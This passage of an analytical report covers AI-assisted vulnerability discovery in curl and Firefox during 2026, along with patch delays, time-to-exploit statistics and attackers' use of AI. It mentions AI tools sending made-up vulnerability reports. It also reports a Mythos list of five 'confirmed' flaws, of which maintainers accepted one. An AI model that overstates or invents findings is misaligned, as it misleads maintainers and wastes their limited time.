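The growth of the catalogue gives another rough estimate. The number of records rose by about 20% from 2024 to 2025. Another 20% rise would have meant about 50,000 records by 13 November 2026, but the actual number was twice that. If AI caused all of the excess, it was responsible for about half of the year's records. The changes in reporting must account for some of the excess, which lowers the estimate. But AI tools have probably also found some of the 50,000 flaws expected from the old trend, which people would otherwise have found themselves. The share of recorded flaws found with AI could therefore be more than half, even if fewer than half of the records exist only because of AI.

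## Whether curl and Firefox are running out of vulnerabilities

The CVE catalogue covers thousands of projects, so its growth cannot show whether any one program is running low on vulnerabilities. Individual projects whose developers search the code thoroughly and keep dated records provide a better test. Two of the best documented are the data-transfer program curl and the web browser Firefox. curl has 176,000 lines of code and an estimated 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers.

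### Measuring depletion by age

In *Approaching zero bugs* (30 April 2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, proposed a way to tell whether a project has nearly run out of flaws. He reasons that if tools can find almost every flaw, they should soon have only recent ones left to find. The time between a flaw entering the code and being found should then fall towards zero, and the number of bug fixes should fall too.

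The queue model gives the same result. If searchers find a share λ of the latent flaws each month while new ones keep arriving, the average flaw stays hidden for 1/λ months. In the worked example, a tool that made searching ten times faster would eventually cut the average age at discovery from 50 months to 5. But the average would fall slowly, and a year after the tool arrived, half of the flaws being found would still be older than the tool.

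The average age of the flaws people find can also fall because developers have started adding flaws faster, even if nothing has been depleted. Stenberg's other measure, the number of flaws found, helps to separate the two cases, since depletion lowers it and a higher introduction rate eventually raises it.

Neither had begun to fall in curl by 30 April, and Stenberg concluded that the project was not close to zero. The median flaw had been in the code for more than seven years, according to daily.dev's summary of a post he wrote in December 2024. Stenberg called a single project very weak statistical evidence. It was also early for this test, since AI tools had been searching curl intensively for less than a year. He was looking for a fall in the median across all 188 flaws in curl's history, and a few young ones could hardly change that.

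### More reports, and better ones

In September 2025, a security team of seven maintainers assessed the three or four vulnerability reports that curl received each week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Many reports at that time described flaws that a language model had made up. The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026, partly to discourage made-up ones.

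The false reports had largely disappeared by spring, but the overall number of reports kept growing. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* (2026) that by late May curl was getting more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. About 15% of the reports in April described real vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before AI tools became common, and many of the others described ordinary bugs.

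The maintainers were also running AI tools. Over eight to ten months, AISLE's tool, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. On 6 May, the maintainers received a report from Anthropic's Mythos that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the security team agreed with only one, of low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was a bug but not a vulnerability.

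In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg called the excitement about the model mostly marketing. He also said that earlier tools had already found the easier bugs and that new ones were slowly becoming harder to find, which fits depletion.

The short list from Mythos missed many of curl's vulnerabilities. The next release, on 24 June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl at the time. AISLE found six of them, and says in *AISLE Discovers 6 CVEs in curl* (2026) that Stenberg's post about Mythos had prompted a wave of research.

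### curl's record for 2026

The table combines Stenberg's release notes for January, April, June and September with his later weekly letters. The March figures come from the running totals in the January and April notes.

| Release | Days since the previous release | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 30 days | Bug fixes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.18.0, January | 63 | 6 | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| 8.19.0, March | 63 | 4 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
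| 8.20.0, 29 April | 49 | 8 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| 8.21.0, 24 June | 56 | 18 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 8.22.0, 2 September | 70 | 10 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 8.23.0, 14 October | 42 | 24 | 17.1 | not available |
| Next release, due 9 December | 56 | 19 so far | 10.2 | not available |

If curl discloses all 19 pending vulnerabilities on 9 December, its total for 2026 will be 89, including one in a small companion program, compared with 170 in all previous years combined. Stenberg's forecasts were too low all year. In April he expected close to 50, and in late May the project's estimate was 55. In his weekly letter of 18 September, he wondered whether the total would stay below 80.

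Bug fixes, the second of his measures, fell to about four a day by the September release, but the maintainers worked less for one month of that period. In November, Stenberg counted a little over 200 fixes in just over three weeks. That is about nine a day, the highest rate in the record, so this measure shows no sign of depletion. But the rate partly reflects how many people are working, as it does in Neuhaus and Plattner's data, and curl has merged code from more authors in 2026 than in any earlier year.

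Old flaws were still turning up after April. One of the 18 patched in June's release dated from March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Another flaw in curl's 2026 vulnerability records affects versions back to 7.10.6, released in 2003. These cases show that the tools had not already found every flaw in the oldest code, but they do not give a median age. Because curl lists the affected versions for every flaw, anyone could calculate the median age of those found since April, which would be a much more sensitive test than the median for curl's whole history.

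### A month off and two empty lists

curl received almost no vulnerability reports in July 2026, because its maintainers had stopped accepting them. They were exhausted and took the month off from security reports. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg says that one report reached his private email address, and he ignored it. Other projects that he helps with, which took no break, saw no real slowdown. A count of reports would show a sharp fall in July that had nothing to do with the number of flaws.

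The evidence from August is harder to explain away. Stenberg expected a backlog of reports to arrive when the project reopened, but in his weekly letter of 23 August he wrote that only a few had come in and that no new vulnerability had been confirmed that week. A day later he wrote that only three vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. Mythos could find no more, and Codex Security found none. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that ZeroPath found none either.

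The maintainers had fixed what their tools reported, the tools had stopped reporting anything, and outside researchers were finding little. That is what maintainers would see if their project were running out of vulnerabilities.

AISLE then ran its own tool on the same code and had sent 29 findings by the next day. curl's team accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities and judged one to be a false alarm. The other 22 were ordinary bugs. Fixes for the six vulnerabilities went into the September release.

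That came close to the test of depletion proposed earlier, in which a second kind of tool searches the same code. Six vulnerabilities was a modest result, but many more followed. Between 24 August and 5 December, curl's team confirmed 50 vulnerabilities beyond the three already waiting. The project had published or confirmed 39 in 2026 before 24 August.

Some of the 50 may have entered the code after August, since curl keeps changing, but most were probably already there, because a single audit of existing code found so many of them within a few weeks. The empty lists in August therefore showed that particular tools, used in particular ways, could find no more flaws, but were little evidence of how many were left.

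### How far to trust the comparison

AISLE sells the tool that produced these results and used the comparison as advertising. Cohere, an AI company, bought AISLE in November. curl's maintainers use the tool and praise it publicly, so they are not fully independent either. But they decided which findings were vulnerabilities, and Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE's findings came in. The six flaws are therefore solid evidence that the other tools missed something.

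The six-to-zero score is much weaker evidence that AISLE's tool is better. Mythos and Codex Security had already searched curl, and the maintainers had repaired what they found. AISLE's tool searched afterward, so the score counts flaws the earlier tools missed but not the ones they found. A fair comparison would run all the tools on the same old version of curl with the same budget.

AISLE's record shows that one company's tool can also improve faster than it uses up the supply of vulnerabilities. By its count, AISLE found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities: five before February, six in the June release, six in September and 18 in October. AISLE says on its page about curl that it had improved the product in late summer, and the October flaws came from a full audit that Stenberg requested. By searching more thoroughly with a better tool, AISLE tripled the number of vulnerabilities it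 found in code it had already searched several times.

On 15 September, three weeks after Stenberg reported that Mythos had found nothing, an Anthropic researcher used the company's new OSS Scanner to find a curl flaw that the curl team rated high severity, the first to get that rating since October 2023. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run code on a machine that was uploading data to it, though Stenberg considers a successful attack unlikely. Anthropic does not seem to say which model the scanner uses, so the improvement could have come from a newer model or from a better way of directing Mythos.

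The flaw also shows that severe vulnerabilities can remain after heavy searching. Nearly everything else found in curl during 2026 was of low or medium severity, and in May Stenberg had taken comfort that almost nobody found anything terrible. One severe flaw is too few to estimate how often others remain, but it can matter more to users than dozens of minor ones.

Years of fuzzing may already have removed most of curl's easy-to-find memory errors, leaving the logic errors that language models are better at spotting. Of 81 vulnerabilities that the team had confirmed in 2026 by November, only 14 came from mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. Fuzzing is particularly good at finding memory errors because they tend to make a program crash.

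### A slower autumn, or a stricter count

The October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities. Stenberg had announced 22 a week earlier, and the team confirmed two more before the release. Two days after the release, five others were already waiting. Later that month, about ten new reports arrived each day for several days, according to the letter of 24 October.

The rate of confirmed flaws then dropped. The project had 18 waiting for the next release on 14 November and 19 on 5 December. In the week to 21 November, it received eight reports, and none proved to be a vulnerability.

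This drop is hard to interpret because the team had also become stricter. Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team now dismisses more far-fetched problems that it might once have given a CVE record. He was describing the 45 findings that arrived from Anthropic's scanner on 5 November. The team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no problem. The remaining finding was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. On 5 December, another 25 findings from the scanner, all of which Anthropic rated low, were still waiting because the team had put them off until after the release. If the team accepts the same share of those, they will add about three vulnerabilities.

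Stenberg also points out that minor flaws are hard to count, because programs can combine curl's many options in an almost infinite number of ways. AI models keep finding odd combinations that do something unexpected but that nobody is likely to use, and these findings may never run out. Whether they count depends on how the maintainers define a vulnerability, so a project could appear to be running out of vulnerabilities just by narrowing the definition. Counting only the more serious flaws would avoid most of this problem, but curl has too few of them to show a trend.

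A quiet few weeks in November are only modest evidence of depletion, because August was quiet too and the record release came out seven weeks later.

### What it costs the maintainers

curl has kept its backlog of confirmed vulnerabilities small by fixing nearly all of them in the next release. In the terms of the queue model, its repair rate has roughly kept up with discovery. This has taken a great deal of work from a few people. Stenberg usually works about 50 hours a week on curl. In May he was working more than ever, spending almost all his days on security reports, and his wife had become worried about his hours.

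Judging reports takes most of the time. In his October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says each one takes hours or days to assess, but fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Better reports take longer, because a maintainer can dismiss an invented flaw quickly but has to investigate a plausible one. People who run the same tools also send duplicates. For each real flaw, the team works out when it entered the code and writes a public explanation. It also adapts the fixes to three older versions of curl, which took 55 patches in October.

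On 26 October, the curl project began handling flaws of low and medium severity in public. These made up more than 90% of reports in recent years. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hopes that volunteers will help to assess reports and check fixes. He concedes that attackers will also see the flaws earlier, and says the project cannot avoid this. Checking fixes has become more urgent because researchers now run AI tools on every new set of patches to look for omissions and similar mistakes nearby.

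The change did bring in more newcomers who send fixes, many of them using AI, which may raise the project's repair capacity. But somebody has to review that code too. Stenberg found its quality uneven and limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time. If reviewers became less careful, the tools that help people repair curl could also add flaws to it.

### Firefox's 423 fixes in a month

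Firefox had a larger surge in security bugs than curl, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, interpreted it more optimistically. Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month in 2025, 258 in total. It fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April.

The February figure includes the first results of a partnership with Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). The stronger model was only part of the reason for the increase. Mozilla's engineers also built a system that assigns parts of the code to many copies of a model, has each copy test suspected flaws by running the browser, and discards any that it cannot reproduce, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening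 Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla had already found many flaws this way with Opus 4.6.

Outsiders reported 41 of the other 152 bugs that Mozilla fixed in April. Mozilla's own staff found the remaining 111, about a third of them with Mythos, a third with other models and a third by older methods. So AI found at least four-fifths of the bugs fixed that month. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old, which by Stenberg's measure suggests that the project is still finding its old vulnerabilities.

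Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 vulnerabilities as high severity, a far larger share than in curl, but the two projects' ratings are not comparable. Mozilla gives a high rating to any dangerous type of memory error without checking whether an attacker could use it, and most attacks on Firefox would need to combine several flaws. Most of these flaws also don't appear separately in the public CVE catalogue, because Mozilla groups those that its own staff find. Three CVE records cover 316 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150.

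### Mozilla's claim that defenders can find them all

Mozilla's post announcing the results, "The zero-days are numbered", argued that the browser's defects are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all", as quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Part of the argument was that Mythos had found no bug that an excellent human researcher could not have found. If so, better models are mostly finding familiar kinds of mistakes faster, not continually discovering new kinds. Stenberg made the same observation about curl.

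This makes exhaustion more plausible, but it does not show that Firefox is near it. Any fixed body of code has a finite number of flaws, but there could be far more than anyone has found. Firefox also gains new code with every release. In its May account, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of the browser's latent flaws, and it shipped more fixes from the same effort in two small updates after version 150. Its monthly chart ends with April's peak, so it does not show whether discoveries later fell, as they would if Firefox were running out of flaws.

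Two other parts of Mozilla's work may do more than the 271 fixes to limit the number of vulnerabilities in Firefox over the long run. Mozilla plans to scan each change as developers add it, which would reduce the number of new flaws that reach users. It had also already redesigned part of the browser after researchers repeatedly used one technique to escape the browser's protections. The AI models tried that technique many times and failed. Such a redesign can make a whole group of flaws useless to attackers without anyone finding each one.

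### Why these two are a favourable sample

Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Python and git, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same rush of reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains Linux's stable releases, also gave some support to the comparison with AISLE. He replied to Stenberg that he was seeing the same pattern in Linux, but he gave no counts. Fort also links to two rounds of AISLE's results for the video program FFmpeg, both from August 2026. The first included 21 security issues, six of which received CVE records. Three weeks later, the company announced six more CVE records, all for flaws of high or critical severity, one of which had survived for 19 years.

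Few projects could respond as curl and Firefox did. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and the company had early access to Mythos, its own testing infrastructure and staff who hunt for flaws every day. curl is much smaller, but it has experienced maintainers, paying customers, thousands of tests and a lead developer who works on it full time. Many open-source projects depend on one volunteer, and even important ones can lose their maintainers. The current maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, will stop work on it in April 2027, according to Stenberg's letter of 16 October. If nobody replaces them, flaws in the library could go unfixed while AI tools keep finding more.

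curl and Firefox had also been through years of testing and audits before the current tools arrived. A project without that history probably has more easy flaws, so its first AI search should find more and bring a larger immediate improvement, provided that someone can do the repairs.

AI can also copy a project faster than its maintainers can fix its flaws. In autumn 2026, two AI-assisted versions of curl written in the programming language Rust appeared. One cost $8,600 and took a little over three weeks to turn 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. During those weeks, the original project fixed about 200 bugs and a few vulnerabilities, and Stenberg notes that neither copy has those fixes. By his estimate, Rust would have prevented only 14 of the 81 flaws confirmed in curl by then. A copy can therefore contain many of the original's logic errors, and fixing them in curl doesn't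 protect people who use the copy.

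## How long patches take and how soon attacks begin

curl's maintainers fix nearly every confirmed flaw in their next release, but users still have to install it. Patch latency covers both delays, and a project can keep the first short while its users fall further behind on the second. The stock of flaws would then shrink in the project's source code and grow on the machines that attackers target.

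### From report to fix

Public records rarely show when a vendor first learned of a flaw, so the largest sample with dates comes from companies that test their own applications. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) covers 1.6 million applications with 141 million findings, mostly from automated scans. A flaw counts as fixed when a later scan no longer detects it.

Half of the flaws were still open after 243 days, compared with 252 days in the previous year's edition. A tenth were still open after five years. Almost none would have lasted that long if the chance of repair had stayed constant, as the simple exponential formula assumes.

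| Time since discovery | Still open in Veracode's data | Still open if the chance of repair were constant |
|---|---|---|
| 243 days | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 42% | 35% |
| 2 years | 28% | 12% |
| 5 years | 10% | 0.5% |

A flaw that is still unfixed after one year has about a two-in-three chance of being unfixed after two. Developers presumably repair easy or urgent flaws first, and some applications have nobody working on them. The fastest teams fix about 16% of their flaws a month, while the slowest fix almost none.

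Veracode concludes that companies are creating flaws faster than they can repair them. The share of organisations with flaws more than a year old rose from 74% to 82%. But Veracode partly attributes the rise to wider testing, and a company that scans more of its old code will find more old flaws even if it has added no new ones. The analysis also does not measure how much of the code AI wrote, so it is not evidence that AI caused the increase.

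Even a count of repairs can be too high. Some developers scanned the wrong files by mistake. When they next scanned the right ones, thousands of findings disappeared and the system marked them as fixed. Veracode excluded these mass closures after finding that the top 0.01% accounted for more than a tenth of all closed findings.

Flaws in third-party components, such as open-source libraries, have a longer half-life, at 358 days. Veracode finds them by checking each application's components against a database of known flaws, so in many cases the library's maintainers have probably already published a fix that the company hasn't adopted. Adopting it can be difficult when another library depends on the faulty one, because the update can break the library that depends on it. Third-party code accounts for 9% of the flaws that stay open for more than a year, but 66% of those that are both severe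 and highly exploitable.

### From fix to installation

The best recent data on patch installation cover flaws that attackers are known to use, which organisations have the most reason to patch. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* examines flaws on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In 2025, organisations fully patched 26% of them, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to patch. The sample included more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop.

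Verizon's data end in November 2025, five months before Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. Patching had therefore begun to slow before disclosures surged in 2026, and the data do not cover how organisations coped with that surge.

Organisations completed only about a quarter of the patching, so the median of 43 days probably covers only the flaws they fully patched. The others have no completion date to include.

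Qualys, a security company that supplied part of Verizon's data, reports a much shorter median of 9 days from detection to closure, based on more than a billion records (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Each record appears to cover one instance of a flaw, such as one unpatched server, whereas Verizon's 43 days is the time until an organisation has dealt with a flaw completely.

Suppose a company has 100 servers with the same flaw. It has patched half of them by day 9 and 90 of them by day 43, and it has lost track of the other ten. The median time to patch is 9 days, and it would be the same whether the company patched the last ten on day 44 or never. But an attacker may need only one unpatched server.

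In Qualys's data, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million instances, had no prospect of being closed soon. Some machines in this group cannot get a patch because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. In 2026, CISA issued a separate directive on unsupported devices at the edge of agencies' networks, such as old routers.

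The slowdown came from a larger workload. By day 28, Qualys's customers had closed about 343 million instances in 2025, roughly 127 million more than in 2024. But the total number of instances had grown by 232 million, from 296 million to 527 million. Part of that growth could come from Qualys monitoring more machines, which would raise the count without making any one company less safe.

Verizon suggested that the data might show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast organisations can work. Abbasi goes further and argues that more staff, tools or process cannot close the gap, and that only automated repair of the kind Qualys promotes can. Qualys's own figures make this doubtful. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of instances grew more than fourfold, yet the share still open at day 28 fell from about 45% to 27%. Organisations kept up for those two years through ordinary improvements,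 and one bad year is weak evidence of a permanent limit. A limit is more plausible for the first week after detection, when even the best organisations fix only 30% to 40% of instances, according to Verizon's report as quoted by runZero.

Flaws that are not on CISA's list probably wait longer, as the median of about 100 days in Lohn and Jackson's model suggests.

### Why estimates of time to exploit disagree

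Recent reports by security companies measure different things and give three different figures for how soon attackers exploit a typical flaw. One is 80 days, another is 5 days, and the third is a week before the patch exists.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | CVE record published | First evidence of an attack | Median of 120 days (2025) | Median of 80 days (first half of 2026) |
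| Rapid7 | Flaw published | CISA lists the flaw | Median of 8.5 days (2024) | Median of 5 days (2025) |
| Mandiant | Patch released | First attack | Mean of −1 day (2024) | Mean of −7 days (2025) |

VulnCheck's figures come from Garrity (2026), *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. They include every flaw for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the period, even flaws that had been public for years, which pull the median up. Rapid7 (2026) uses CISA's shorter list and measures the time until a flaw is listed, which can be later than the first attack. Its result also depends heavily on which average is used, since the mean over the same flaws was 28.5 days and the median was 5.

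Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has the longest series. Its mean time to exploitation was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The mean was 32 days in 2021 and 2022 and 5 days in 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Of the 138 exploited flaws in the 2023 sample, attackers used 97 before a patch was available and 41 only afterwards.

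Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the latest mean of −7 days as a sign that attacks routinely begin before a patch. The 2023 sample supports that for the flaws Mandiant tracks, but a negative mean alone would not, because one attack that stays secret for a year can make the mean negative even when many others begin after a patch. The dates are also uncertain because victims and vendors often don't disclose when the first attack happened, or give only the month or quarter, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*.

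The mean and median time from a patch to the first attack can differ widely. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers exploit five flaws, and the vendor publishes each flaw and its patch on the same day. The first attacks come 400 days before publication, 20 days before, and 80, 120 and 185 days after. Users therefore have at least 80 days to install three of the patches, but the other two are published after the attacks have begun. The mean is −7 days and the median is 80. A reader would conclude from the mean alone that patches always come too late, or from the median alone that users have nearly three months to install them.

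These averages cover only flaws that attackers have exploited, and most flaws have no known attack. A median of 80 days therefore doesn't mean that attackers will probably exploit a newly published flaw within 80 days.

### Whether attackers are getting faster

VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days to 80, but the earliest attacks did not become more common. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The share attacked on or before the day of publication was 23.6% in 2024 and 29% in 2025, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), and fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. So the median must have fallen mainly because attackers used more flaws after the first month.

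Growth in disclosures may account for part of the fall in the median delay. Suppose attackers start using 10 of the flaws disclosed each year in that same year and 10 more the year after. If the number of disclosures stays constant, half of the flaws they start using each year are new. If disclosures then double and attackers use the same share of them, that year they start using 20 new flaws and 10 from the year before. The median delay falls, although attackers don't start using any flaw sooner than before.

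Google's count of flaws exploited before a patch was available also shows no clear trend. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Rapid7 does report that the number of newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity with confirmed attacks rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. Its count leaves out older and less severe flaws, so it could double even if attackers were no more active overall.

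Once somebody publishes working attack code, the delay is much shorter. Cornelißen cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that 88% of attacks using such code began within 48 hours of its publication. This measurement starts after most of the difficult work is done, and it leaves out flaws for which nobody has published code. It is a better guide than VulnCheck's median for someone whose software already has a public exploit.

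### How many flaws attackers use

The number of known exploited vulnerabilities depends heavily on who keeps the list. For the first half of 2026, CISA's list had 82 and the security company Flashpoint's had 239, according to Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*. VulnCheck's list had 495, a third of them in software for managing websites, including many WordPress add-ons. Attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws on decoy servers that VulnCheck runs. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list, so an organisation that patches from that list alone will miss many flaws that attackers use.

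VulnCheck's total of 495 flaws equals about 1.4% of the CVE records published in those six months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The total includes flaws from earlier years, so 1.4% is not quite the share of new flaws that attackers use. Of the roughly 35,000 flaws published in the half-year, attackers are known to have used about 200, or 0.6%, within a month. More will come to light, because evidence of an attack often appears long after the flaw is published.

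Garrity took the falling share as a sign that attackers had not kept pace with the increase in disclosures, and concluded that the danger from AI discovery had been exaggerated. Cornelißen reports that by mid-November, VulnCheck's list had 1,363 entries for 2026, already about 54% more than the 884 for all of 2025. These later numbers are less reassuring, because the share was still about 1.4% while total disclosures were much larger than in June.

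If VulnCheck counted the same way throughout, it added about 82 flaws a month in the first half of the year and about 190 a month after that. Some of the increase may come from better monitoring, or from attacks that began well before evidence of them appeared. Still, a stable share of a fast-growing total means attackers are using many more flaws than before. CISA's shorter list would not show this if most of the additions are of a kind it leaves out.

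Attackers have not exploited flaws found by AI tools especially often. Garrity found evidence of attacks on 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%. Many of the 1,061 were only a few months old, so the share will probably rise. The count also omits any flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret.

### Attackers' use of AI

Attackers use AI, but it is hard to measure how much it helps them find or exploit flaws, because an attack leaves traces of the exploit but seldom of the tool that helped write it. Google's security researchers have identified one attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and they believe AI helped develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, but *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says early discovery may have prevented this. This was the first such case Google had found, which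 suggests that others were rare or well hidden.

Verizon studied what attackers asked AI for help with. The median attacker used or researched AI for 15 documented techniques, and some did so for 40 or 50. Most of the malicious software they developed with AI did nothing new. For the typical technique, researchers already knew of 55 other programs that did the same thing, and fewer than 2.5% of cases involved a rare technique. AI seems mainly to have saved these attackers time on familiar work.

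This evidence covers attacks up to late 2025. Kutscher likewise writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches, and that most intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. Models have since become far better at writing exploits, so findings from 2025 are a poor guide to what attackers can do at the end of 2026.

Stronger claims have weak support. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for its report, says AI is cutting the time before attacks begin from months to hours. Some attacks do start within hours, but VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 was still 80 days. Verizon's data do show that exploiting flaws has become the most common way into an organisation, at 31% of breaches, ahead of stolen passwords at 13%, which makes slow patching riskier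 with or without AI.

### What attackers learn from a fix

Rescorla's argument against disclosure rested on the assumption that attackers learn from published fixes. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out the mistake from what changed. In open-source projects, the change is often visible before most users have a release to install. AI models can read such changes quickly, and CISA expects attackers' use of AI to shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks.

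Coordinated disclosure limits this risk only while the flaw stays secret, and PHP's maintainers lost that protection in October 2026. EconoTimes reported that the CVE numbers of their unpublished flaws had leaked and that they had brought the release forward. Attack attempts still began four days before the fix, which is a time to exploit of −4 days by Mandiant's definition.

Before a patch was available, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their websites to protect them, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). This keeps out attackers but also hinders ordinary visitors, and an organisation can't do it for long.

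SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation. A day later the security company Dataminr questioned whether a wider wave of breaches was arriving, in an analysis listed by Hendrix and Faler. The leak had alerted defenders too, and the publicity may have made them patch faster than usual. Some successful attacks may also remain undiscovered, since attackers who want to stay in a network have good reason to avoid detection.

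The danger continued after October, and even owners who had patched promptly had to install the second fix in November. An organisation that took 43 days, Verizon's median, would have finished installing the first fix only on 3 December, and others may never install either fix.

### Faster patching and its costs

The US government has responded by asking its agencies to patch a few flaws much faster and most of the others later. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive of 10 June, binds civilian federal agencies but not private companies. It sets the deadline for each flaw with four questions:

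- Can outsiders reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

In the worst case, where a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether attackers have already broken in, according to CyberScoop. Agencies have 180 days from June, until 7 December, to start meeting the deadlines, so it is too early to know whether they can comply. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, makes its own related rules mandatory on the same date.

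Few flaws should need the three-day deadline. Paubox reports that when CISA analysed one large agency, only 1% of its flaws needed to be fixed that quickly, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. The directive thus lets more flaws stay unpatched so that the dangerous ones are fixed faster. This makes sense if CISA can identify the dangerous ones. But the second question depends on a list that leaves out many exploited flaws, and CISA usually adds a flaw only after somebody has become a victim. Some organisations try to act sooner. Qualys's customers patched 64 million instances in 2025 before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than in 2024, although this was a smaller share of the total.

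Patching everything at top speed takes extra staff and may cause outages. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos had found, according to Hendrix and Faler. The November outages that the press linked to hurried patching also affected Apple and the National Security Agency, and all happened within about a week. The timing is suggestive, but large organisations also have outages for other reasons, and the press reports do not establish how many of these resulted from a patch.

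Testing a patch for another week lowers the risk of an outage but gives attackers another week to exploit the flaw. By VulnCheck's figures, attackers are known to use only about one new flaw in 180 within a month of publication, so the extra week is probably worth it for most patches. For a flaw like PHP2Shell, on a public web server that attackers are already probing, the extra week is not worth it. This assessment is based on attackers' behaviour in early 2026. If AI lets them turn a larger share of published fixes into working attacks, patching quickly will be the better choice more often.

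## What practitioners and forecasters expect

Nobody has measured how many flaws remain in the world's software, or how much of that software has nobody to repair it. The only published answers to such questions are the judgements of people who work in security. These judgements are weaker evidence than measurements, and many of the people who make them also sell a solution. They are most useful when they include reasons that readers can compare with data, or a numerical forecast that could turn out wrong.

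### Schneier on four kinds of software

Schneier's April 2026 essay for CSO is about "instant software", programs that an AI writes on demand for one person or organisation and that the user may soon delete. He deliberately takes an optimistic view, so he mostly describes the conditions under which defenders would win rather than predicting that they will. The main condition is that AI can repair flaws as well as find them. Defenders' prospects also depend on the kind of software.

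| Software | Who can find flaws | Who can repair them | Schneier's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Probably anyone with a copy of the product, once AI no longer needs the source code | The vendor, but large customers test patches before installing them | Depends on how fast reliable patches reach users |
| Open-source | Anyone, because the code is public | Maintainers | The same, with more attacks |
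| Old programs and connected devices | Attackers with AI tools, helped by low quality | Often nobody | Attackers concentrate here if patching fails |
| Instant | Few outsiders, because they have no copy | AI tools, while writing the program | Favours defenders |

For old software that nobody can patch, Schneier suggests using AI systems to inspect incoming data and block attacks before they reach the flaw. The flaw would remain in the software but be harder to exploit.

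Part of Schneier's case for instant software is that attackers would gain less from each flaw they find. A flaw in a popular program can be used against thousands of victims, but custom-made programs all differ, so each flaw has fewer victims. If Wang and colleagues are right that shared models produce the same insecure code in unrelated projects, these programs may differ less than Schneier expects. An attacker who knows which flaws a model tends to produce could guess at one without seeing the code. Schneier also accepts that many of these programs will stay on networks for a long time.

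The controlled tests of AI repair were fairly encouraging, although some patches that passed automatic checks were wrong. But people who run AI tools on other people's software often don't send a patch. In October, Stenberg said that AI-assisted reports are easy to generate and hard to process, and that they rarely contain fixes.

### Anthropic's two periods

In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic predicted a risky interim period in which AI finds flaws quickly and people patch them slowly. After that, it expects important code to be much better protected and hacking far less common, because developers will use strong models to catch flaws before release. Mozilla is similarly hopeful about Firefox. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders also gain the advantage once both sides search hard enough.

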